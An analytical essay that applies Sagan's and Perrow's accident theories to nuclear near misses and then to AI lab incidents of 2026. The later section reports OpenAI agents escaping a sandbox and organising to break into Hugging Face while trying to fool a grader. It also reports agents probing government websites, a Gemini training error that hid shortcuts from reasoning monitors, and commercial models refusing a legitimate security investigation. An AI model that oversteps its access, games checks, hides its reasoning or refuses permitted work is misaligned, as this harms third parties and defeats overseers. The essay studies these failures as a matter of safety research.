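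The attacker has an organization too, which slows it down. It would have to test the new capability, rewrite its plans and coordinate thousands of steps. This might take longer than the opportunity lasted, so a vulnerable period can pass without an attack. From the 1960s to the 1980s the United States was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, but according to Winter-Levy, never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

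The threatened state may not know that it needs to respond, however. It would see a rival covering the ocean with sensors or filling orbit with interceptors, and could begin to respond. But it might not notice that the rival's AI had become much better at analyzing intelligence the rival already collected. The Soviet navy did not notice the tap on its cable, so it had no reason to change a system that seemed to work.

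Pimpale suggests that a treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power that states use for military research. But he thinks the leading state would have no incentive to sign, since only the state that is behind would gain. This may be too pessimistic if the lead is likely to change. A government that could be behind in two years has some reason to accept limits while it is ahead, if it can check whether its rival is keeping to them.

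## Nuclear accidents and near misses

Keeping bombers ready to take off within minutes makes them hard to destroy on the ground, but it leaves their crews little time to notice a mistake. Measures that help forces survive an attack, Sagan's second requirement for stable deterrence, can therefore undermine his third, that nobody uses a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority. Waltz expected states to meet both requirements. Sagan did most of his archival work on the third, and it provides his richest evidence against Waltz.

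### Two theories of dangerous technology

Charles Perrow set out his theory of normal accidents in 1984, after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in any system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled.

In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily understand. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Most pairs never interact, but the designers have to know which ones do, and many accidents involve three or more parts. In a tightly coupled system, nobody has time to stop and think once something goes wrong. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so confusion in one department rarely harms the others, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex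 and tightly coupled, so a few small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before the operators understand what is happening.

Perrow thought that managing a complex system requires people on the spot to use their judgment, while managing a tightly coupled one requires strict obedience to central rules. He doubted that one organization could do both.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that seemed to avoid serious accidents in dangerous work, including air traffic control centers and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Carrier crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck, surrounded by fuel and explosives. Many of the sailors are barely out of their teens and soon leave for another posting, yet serious accidents are rare. Rank governs routine work, but when the deck gets busy, authority shifts to whoever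 knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor may halt flight operations.

The Berkeley group developed high-reliability theory from such cases. The theory holds that some organizations can run hazardous systems with very few accidents. The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the usual features of such organizations, including independent channels for communication and decisions, constant training, a culture that prizes safety, rehearsals of imagined failures, and study of past accidents and near misses.

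*More Will Be Worse* reduces this advice to backup safeguards, learning from mistakes and a strong culture, and raises doubts about each. Backups can make a system harder to understand. Learning from mistakes is difficult because leaders would rather blame an operator than a procedure. Blaming the operator clears the leaders, and firing someone is cheaper than redesigning the work. A strong culture can also make people protective of the organization's reputation, scornful of outsiders and willing to cover things up.

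Engineers have criticized both schools. Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that the findings of high-reliability research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) also think Perrow is too pessimistic about what good design can achieve. Reliability and safety are different, and the difference is clearer in a nuclear force than in most systems. Its weapons must always work when the president gives the order and never otherwise, and a measure that serves the first aim may harm the second.

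### Why Sagan chose the American arsenal

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan tested high-reliability theory against Perrow's theory by studying near misses and what the organizations did afterwards. He could not test them by counting accidental nuclear wars, since both theories are consistent with there being none in a few decades. If high-reliability theory is right, backups should catch errors and each alarm should lead to a repair. Perrow's theory implies that trouble should come from combinations of failures that nobody foresaw, and Sagan added that internal politics would often keep organizations from fixing the cause.

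He chose the American arsenal because it should favor the optimists. Preventing an accidental war was a top priority for the people in charge, who would suffer from one along with everyone else. The Strategic Air Command also had ample money and disciplined crews who lived apart from civilian society. Its record was impressive in some respects. For example, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, its B-52 bombers flew about 20 million miles on airborne alert without a reported accident.

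The nuclear command was an easier case for Sagan's own theory than this suggests. Secrecy kept outsiders from checking the command's work, and its crews had to be ready to use their weapons and also to refrain from using them. Air traffic controllers face neither problem. A deeper difficulty is that an error caught in time can support either theory, because optimists can cite the catch and pessimists the error. Judging between the theories therefore depends largely on what stopped each incident and whether it would have worked under worse conditions.

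### October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Strategic Air Command went to its highest alert of the Cold War. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, it put nuclear warheads on nine of ten test missiles. On October 26, officers launched the tenth over the Pacific in a test scheduled before the crisis. According to Sagan, nobody had considered that the Soviets might detect the nuclear alert and then misread the launch. Arms Control Wonk (2010) points out that Moscow had no early-warning satellite in orbit at the time, so a gap in Soviet technology prevented a misunderstanding.

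Around midnight on October 25, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for a human intruder, and raised the sabotage alarm. Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* describes how a wiring mistake at Volk Field in Wisconsin set off the alarm for war instead. Pilots there ran to nuclear-armed interceptors, with one man in each aircraft, until an official drove onto the runway to stop them.

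On October 27, Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 spy plane toward the North Pole to collect fallout from Soviet nuclear tests. Neither the White House nor the top of the Pentagon had thought about the flight. The northern lights kept Maultsby from navigating by the stars, and he strayed over Siberia. According to National Security Archive (2008), which draws on research by the journalist Michael Dobbs, the Air Force could follow the plane by listening to Soviet air defense traffic, but it could not tell Maultsby what it knew because this ability was secret. Navigators got him out by telling him to turn until he saw Orion's Belt off his right wingtip.

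Soviet fighters chased the American pilot, and two U.S. interceptors with nuclear warheads took off to escort him home. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did not learn that the plane was missing until more than an hour and a half after it entered Soviet airspace. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy that Soviet forces could have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, and that this "might push us to a fateful step."

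Dobbs found that the Soviet pilots tried to intercept the U-2 but could not reach it, so the incident is weaker evidence of Soviet restraint than some accounts suggest when they credit the pilots with holding their fire. McNamara responded well once he knew about the flight. He recalled a second U-2 that was already on its way north, canceled the remaining flights and ordered an investigation. The Air Force has never published the results, and its official history of Maultsby's unit describes the flight as "100 per cent successful."

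On October 28 radar operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* places them at Moorestown, New Jersey, and gives the predicted time of impact as 9:02 a.m. Someone had run a tape simulating an attack just as a satellite appeared on the screens. No safeguard caught the mistake, and the operators discovered it only when no explosion occurred in Tampa. Kennedy probably would not have retaliated for a single warhead before someone had checked whether it had hit the city.

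In the most troubling case, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own. When investigators came after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. Sagan found that the command did not change the relevant procedures after the Vandenberg, Malmstrom and Tampa incidents, and repeated many of the same risky operations during a brief alert in October 1973.

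### A bomber over Thule

The American radars at Thule, in Greenland, would have given early warning of a Soviet missile attack. If communication with the base was lost, commanders needed to know whether Soviet missiles had destroyed it or the line had merely failed. The Strategic Air Command therefore kept a B-52 circling overhead so its crew could check. The plane belonged to the airborne alert force, so it carried hydrogen bombs.

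On January 21, 1968, a fire broke out aboard an American B-52 carrying nuclear bombs near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The crew bailed out, and the plane crashed on the sea ice near the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off but did not set off a nuclear explosion. If they had, commanders would have lost contact with both the base's radars and the bomber, and sensors at Thule would have reported a nuclear blast, so a backup meant to prevent a false alarm would have confirmed one. Scott Sagan found that nobody in the Pentagon or at the command's headquarters had imagined this.

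Careful bomb design prevented the worst outcome, which supports the optimists' view. Civilians then ended the airborne alerts, but the Strategic Air Command continued to plan flights of armed B-52s over Thule in future crises. The American and Danish governments claimed that the bomber had been there only because of an emergency, but documents declassified in the 1990s showed that it was on a routine mission. The Black Vault's *1968 Thule Air Base B-52 Crash with 4 Hydrogen Bombs On Board* reports that searchers never accounted for part of one weapon.

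### NORAD's false attacks

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, collected data from warning satellites and radars and passed it to other command posts. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated its false alarms for the Senate, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes three levels of response. Duty officers first discussed odd data in a missile display conference. If they could not rule out an attack, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. At the third level, a missile attack conference brought in the president.

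Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to threat assessments, and none reached the president. The system clearly filtered out a great deal, but four successes are too few to show how reliable the last stage was. A stage that failed half the time would still get four in a row right about 6 percent of the time.

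Two of the four alarms came from equipment that was meant to help. On November 9, 1979, simulated test data got into NORAD's live warning display, which showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that software for testing the computers had somehow passed into the regular display, correcting popular accounts that someone loaded the wrong training tape.

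During the 1979 NORAD false alarm, other command posts received some satellite and radar data directly, and those data showed no missiles. In a memo collected in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers spotted inconsistencies within a minute and judged the warning false in under six. No nuclear-armed aircraft went on alert. Brown concluded that the system corrects its errors before they spread dangerously, and that a rule against connecting the test computer without notice had "eliminated" the chance of a repeat.

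That was overconfident. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported in March 1980 that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and that he did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it. On March 5, during a test at a radar site not yet in service, the system again mistook a simulated target for a real one, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980).

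The people who ran the system already knew about the danger. NORAD's staff had asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. The GAO, Congress's auditor, had warned of serious computer problems at NORAD, but the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the alarm.

Brown's human safeguards did work in November, though one famous story about that day may be wrong. The story is that William Odom, a military aide, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report an all-out attack, then called back to say it was false just as Brzezinski was about to call Carter. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* dates the alarm to shortly before 9 a.m., and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes records of a different early-morning call to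 Odom, about a missile supposedly launched off Oregon. Brzezinski may have confused two separate alarms.

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors carried "a tremendous danger." The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable." Marshall Shulman, who advised the State Department on Soviet policy, found the reply insulting. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

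A 46-cent chip caused the next failures. At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews ran to their planes and started the engines. NORAD's own screens showed no missiles, and its officers had no way to see what NORAD was transmitting to everyone else.

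NORAD constantly sent out messages to confirm that its communication lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Neither the message format nor the chip fault was dangerous alone, but together they produced a false warning of a missile attack. This is a clear example of what Perrow calls a complex interaction.

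Officers soon grew suspicious because the sensors had detected nothing and the screens disagreed. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as already landed. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. This was an unusually harmless-looking case of tight coupling, in which the procedure continued after the reason for it had gone.

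NORAD added a program to catch the error, but on June 6 it happened again and the crews started their engines a second time. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, Brown was far less confident than in his memo of the previous November. He called the situation "very serious" and feared that after repeated false alarms somebody might ignore a real one. He also wrote that officials must be honest among themselves while making repairs with "a minimum of publicity."

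The repairs were sensible. NORAD gave its officers a display of outgoing messages and changed the format of the test message. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting crews. High-reliability theory predicts this kind of learning, but it came after the failure, and NORAD could easily have improved the test message beforehand. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

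Hart and Goldwater judged that the "total system worked properly" because people caught the machines' errors. They were less sure that the officers could have recognized a real attack if false data had come just before it. They also found that four Air Force commands shared management of the warning system, which made it hard to treat as a single system.

### False alarms in Moscow and a stray missile in South Asia

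Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch and then four more, as Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* recounts. The false alarm came at a dangerous time, because Soviet fighters had just shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the warning was false. He later explained that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles and that he did not trust the new system.

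Investigators concluded that the satellite's sensors had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm, and the public did not learn of the incident until the 1990s. Had he reported an attack, other officers would still have had to decide what to do, and ground radars would have found no missiles. But he had to judge before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack, and his reasoning was partly a guess about American strategy that would have been wrong if the United States had planned a small opening strike.

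On January 25, 1995, Russian radars detected a scientific rocket that Norway had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Sagan attributes the false warning that followed to a bureaucratic mix-up in Moscow, where officials failed to pass the notice on. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, unlike the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, which never reached President Carter's. After a few minutes, operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The case shows the risk of relying too much on hotlines and notification agreements, because a message that reaches a government may not reach the people watching the radar.

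The Indian case is the only one here in which a missile crossed into a rival's territory. On March 9, 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometers into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. That August the air force said officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them. One challenged his dismissal in court, arguing that he had been trained only for maintenance.

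Sagan had predicted something like this in 2001. South Asia's arsenals were smaller and simpler than those of the Cold War, but missiles could cross the border in minutes, so the system was more tightly coupled. He described an accident in Hyderabad that January, when a plant manager showing a conventional missile to India's defense secretary touched the start button. Nobody had disconnected the circuits, and the missile killed the program's quality control officer.

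Pakistan's calm response in 2022 fits Waltz's expectations. But India and Pakistan were not in a crisis, and a single missile without a warhead did little damage. If the launch had occurred during the Kargil War, Pakistani officers would have had more reason to treat it as an attack. Punishing three individuals may have been fair, but Sagan would also ask why the equipment made it possible to launch a missile by mistake.

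### How near they were

People who study these incidents mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what would have happened next. In *On the Brink—Really?* (2017), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed several dozen crises and technical incidents and concluded that human prudence and effective safeguards are enough to explain, without luck, why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist in Paris, argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that scholars overrate how well leaders controlled nuclear crises. Governments have still not released many of the records, and a good outcome makes the people involved look more in control than they were.

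One way to separate luck from safety is to ask whether the outcome depended on something that no safeguard was meant to provide. In June 1980, officers at the command posts checked a doubtful warning through direct links to the sensors, which designers had provided for that purpose. At Vandenberg in 1962, safety depended on the Soviets having no satellite to see the launch, which no safeguard was meant to ensure. Tertrais is therefore closer to the truth about the first case, and Pelopidas about the second.

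The 1961 crash of a B-52 at Goldsboro, North Carolina, is harder to classify. The National Security Archive's *Nuclear Vault* describes a report by Sandia National Laboratories on the two hydrogen bombs aboard. Both were set to "safe", but the force of the plane's breakup carried out steps that normally require a person, and both bombs began the sequence leading to detonation. The remaining safeguards held, and neither bomb exploded. An engineer can reasonably count that as a success, even though one accident defeated several safeguards at once.

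Sagan's main answer to the optimists is that the same errors could have ended differently at a worse time. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a warning system detects 90 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand. On a quiet night, when the chance of a real attack is one in a million, an alarm has less than a 0.1 percent chance of being genuine. On the worst night of a crisis, an officer who puts the chance of attack at one in a hundred should think an alarm from the same system about 90 percent likely to be real, and would find it much harder to dismiss. So the calm handling of alarms in 1979 and 1980 is weak evidence about how officers would handle one in a crisis.

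Waltz observed that every country had so far managed to control its nuclear forces, even when those forces were new and crude, and even when relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China were at their bitterest. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, he argued that the stray U-2 and other unplanned events of the Cuban missile crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and that fear of losing control pushed them to end it quickly. On this view, near misses make leaders more careful, so the danger from accidents is partly self-correcting.

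The idea that a near miss can frighten leaders into settling a dispute has some support. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev complained about the U-2 flight in the same message in which he agreed to dismantle the missile sites. But leaders can be frightened only by accidents they hear about, and nobody told Kennedy about the missiles at Malmstrom. They also need time to settle the dispute before a war starts, and the six minutes an alarm may leave a president to decide is too short for that.

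Historians have also revised their account of Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went to higher readiness. An American intelligence estimate the next year concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. A presidential advisory board disagreed in a secret 1990 report, saying the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" (The World, *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015).

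After the report's release, many writers treated the exercise as the closest call since 1962. Using records from the former Eastern bloc, the historian Simon Miles later argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders had not feared an imminent attack. The readiness measures were real, but armed forces often take such measures when a rival exercises nearby, so the measures cannot show what the leaders believed. A count of near misses should probably give this one less than full weight.

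The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* takes a view between these camps. It attributes the high level of safety in past nuclear command systems to basic methods such as keeping critical systems off networks. It would ban AI from these systems, along with other technology that engineers cannot assure is safe, and use as little software as possible. It doubts that the Defense Department will resist adding complexity. If the Department does add it, the good record of the old design will be weak evidence that the new one is safe.

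Perrow's theory also suggests a remedy, because people can loosen a tightly coupled system even when they cannot simplify it. Sagan argues in *On the Brink* that no sensible nuclear policy requires keeping more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger. He has urged India and Pakistan to store warheads apart from their missiles. However, weapons that take hours to prepare may be easier to destroy in a surprise attack, as the bomber bases of the 1950s showed.

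Craig's 2012 reassessment of Sagan, in the journal *International Relations*, argues that if leaders fear nuclear war as much as Waltz says, the next one is more likely to start by accident than by choice. Craig thinks this undermines the realists' hope for a stable balance of power, because endless rivalry will eventually produce a crisis in which nobody contains an accident. But he does not think a single superpower is safe either, because without a serious rival, the organizations that guard its weapons will lose money, talent and discipline, and a small confrontation could then go wrong.

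Craig also finds a conflict in Sagan's advice. Sagan wants nuclear states to make their arsenals safer and other states to forgo nuclear weapons. Craig argues that when a state spends billions on its arsenal, others conclude that it means to keep it, and abstaining looks foolish to them. He proposes a world government strong enough to prevent rearmament. He is persuasive about how other states interpret modernization, but less so about the remedy, because a world government would need organizations too. His argument about complacency would apply especially to them, since they would have no rival.

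### What 77 years without a war can prove

The 77 years since 1949 without an accidental nuclear war also put an upper limit on the yearly risk. If such wars arrive at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in 77 years is

e^(−77r).

If accidental nuclear war has a constant annual rate r, the chance of going 77 years without one falls to 5 percent when r is about 3.0 / 77, or 3.9 percent a year. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, the record therefore rules out only rates higher than that. The true rate could be far lower, since even a rate of zero would fit the record. But a rate of 3.9 percent would make an accidental war about 86 percent likely within the next fifty years.

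The absence of accidental nuclear wars from history is evidence against a very high risk, because many such wars would leave survivors who would know that one had happened. This evidence may still be weaker than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe a war that killed everyone.

Near misses could narrow the range of estimates if people agreed on how dangerous each one was. If ten incidents each had a 1 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war would be about 10 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it would be about 65 percent. Tertrais would choose a figure below 1 percent per incident, and Pelopidas would distrust any figure. This disagreement can't be settled from the archives, because they record what people did and not what they would have done with a different officer on duty.

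The bound also changes if risk grows with the number of nuclear states, as Craig and Sagan expect. The nine current nuclear states have held weapons for about 490 country-years since 1949, using approximate dates for Israel. With no accidental war in that time, the upper limit is about 0.6 percent per country per year, or 5.5 percent a year for all nine. This is higher than 3.9 percent because the world had fewer nuclear states for most of the period, so the early decades without an accidental war are weaker evidence about the present.

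## Accidents inside AI companies

Sagan studied many nuclear near misses decades after they happened. Several AI accidents of 2026 became public within weeks, so we can already ask whether frontier developers, the organizations that train the most capable AI models, fail in the ways he found in the military. Perrow would ask whether ordinary parts combined in a way nobody foresaw. Sagan would also ask whether a safety measure did harm, who noticed, and how soon outsiders heard about it. For the balance-of-power argument, it matters whether a rival detected or contained the problem.

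### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and did not plan to release. Each copy of a model worked as an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. Agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

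OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because the software flaw they were supposed to exploit did not allow a break-in. They had worked out how to produce the right answers without using the flaw, but they expected an automated checker to reject answers obtained that way, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never installed one. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the checker.

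In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments. This is close to what Perrow meant by a complex interaction. By itself, a test with some broken questions is a nuisance, and persistence is usually a good trait in a model. The message board ran on a server meant to supply the agents with software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

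California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the attack. California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls it "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. These are allegations, but OpenAI's own dates give them some support:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
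- On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On July 5, after the software server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and closed the routes they knew about.
- On July 7, the tests resumed. By the next day agents were on the internet again by another route.
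- From July 11 to July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Perhaps nobody foresaw the first escape, but by July staff had seen agents organize, reach the internet and seize a server. The later failure fits Sagan's theory better than Perrow's. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board, and such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. March and Simon's point about categories applies here, since someone trained to look for intruders may see little cause for alarm in traffic from the company's own test.

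Two safety measures also contributed to the accident. The hacking test was a precaution, like the bomber that circled Thule, because companies run such tests to learn how dangerous a model is before they release it. The agents got out through the software server, which was also partly a precaution because it let them install packages without contacting public sites directly.

Safeguards in commercial AI models also hindered the response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff wanted AI models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face did the analysis with an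 open-weight model from Z.ai, a Chinese company.

Hugging Face detected the break-in, shut the intruder out and announced the incident on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on July 20, because of a separate incident. On July 19, agents running another internal model set off an alarm when they gained high-level access to OpenAI's research systems, partly by using what earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI might have taken longer to find out about the Hugging Face attack if those agents had been harder to detect.

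OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on July 21, eight days after it ended. That is very fast by nuclear standards, since the true reason for the bomber's flight over Thule stayed secret for more than two decades. But OpenAI did not describe the full series of earlier warnings until its technical report in August.

Hugging Face's own defenses, rather than a rival AI developer, detected and stopped the attack. This supports Naam's argument for arming defenders more than the idea that AI powers check each other. Having several developers helped in one respect, because Hugging Face could turn to Z.ai's model when Anthropic's refused. Hugging Face's defenses worked only after agents had spent about two and a half days on the attack and reached five customer datasets.

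### Agents on government websites

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and with Census Bureau data. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that the agents reached only public information and that OpenAI found no sign of damage to the SEC's systems. Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, describe the access as unauthorized and date it to the summer. The agencies agreed that no private data had leaked.

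Outsiders found some of this activity. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, searched the records of a public website scanner and a Portuguese web archive. They found crude, failed attempts to hack the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada. Agents had also probed many other American government sites aggressively, sometimes breaking the sites' rules. Transluce, the research lab that published the work, alerted OpenAI to its data.

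The public therefore learned of the activity weeks or months after it happened, and no rival developer is known to have helped find it. The cause is also less clear than in the Hugging Face case. Altman said OpenAI was still reviewing how its agents had used the internet during training and testing. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, notes that former officials had warned in August of the general danger that AI agents could unintentionally intrude into government systems.

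The harm was slight, but the case gives some reason to doubt that governments will respond calmly to each other's AI. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI, even after studying it without time pressure. A government that found foreign AI agents probing its ministries during a crisis would have less time and might reasonably suspect an attack, as in the earlier example of a false alarm over sabotage.

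### Google's misapplied penalty

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

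Here too, a safety measure caused the harm, because the penalty made misconduct harder to see. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts the model discussed openly would have thought it was improving. The accident again had ordinary causes, a common training method and a mistake about where to apply it.

Google itself disclosed the mistake and used it to explain why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. High-reliability theorists would approve of a company that studies its own error and publishes the figures. But the evidence was in Google's training records, so no rival could have noticed the mistake.

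Google's mistake matters to other companies because OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack relies heavily on reading agents' reasoning. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Harold Brown was just as confident of his repairs after NORAD's false alarm of November 1979. OpenAI's claim may be true of those agents, but if the company made the same mistake in a later training run, the agents' reasoning might contain fewer suspicious passages and the monitors might raise fewer alarms, even though the agents behaved no better.

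### Staff who disagree with their companies

Sagan's theory implies that conflict is likely inside AI companies, because their researchers, security staff and executives have different responsibilities. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported his resignation. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

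David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

In November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

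Anthropic's answer is a good one for accidents, since the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal. Companies may even take fewer precautions with internal models. OpenAI's agents had run without several of the safeguards in its customers' versions.

Resignations and worried staff show that people disagree about the risk, but not how large it is, and the people who leave are probably among the most worried. Robinson's complaint deserves more weight than most, because he had led work on the documents that outsiders use to judge OpenAI's safety. The public also hears more from these companies than it heard from the Strategic Air Command. However, if the most cautious people quit, those who stay will be less likely to object the next time someone advises that a test need not stop.

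### Whether AI companies can learn from small failures

AI developers have many serious alarms to learn from, unlike nuclear organizations, which had few. California's complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has described agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

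When accidents are frequent, an organization can find out whether a repair worked. Suppose a company has eight incidents a month, and in the six months after a repair it has 24 instead of the expected 48. If the repair had done nothing, and the incidents were independent, a count that low would occur less than one time in a thousand. Now suppose a nuclear force has one near miss every two years, and in the ten years after a repair it has two instead of the expected five. A count that low would occur about 12 percent of the time even if the repair had done nothing, so after a decade nobody could be confident that it had helped.

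This advantage disappears if the company changes what it counts. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) says that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents, or about a third. In September, Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) reported that OpenAI had started to publish more. A company that went from publishing a third of its incidents to publishing all of them would appear three times as dangerous even if its conduct had not changed. An outsider comparing two companies could likewise mistake fuller disclosure for greater danger.

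OpenAI's responses in July showed both poor and good learning. Its repairs on July 5 and 6 blocked the routes that agents had already used, but agents found another within two days. NORAD had a similar problem in June 1980, when the false warning of June 3 recurred on June 6 despite a first fix. After the break-in, OpenAI made broader changes by blocking the hacking test, shutting down the research model and cutting off most of the network access that agents had used.

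The most promising change makes pausing the default. In June, staff let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Responders can also end an experiment themselves, much as a junior sailor can halt flights on an aircraft carrier. Stopping a test delays a company's work, but unlike grounding bombers, it leaves nobody exposed to attack. AI developers can therefore loosen a tightly coupled system with less risk than nuclear forces can, although competition gives them a reason not to.

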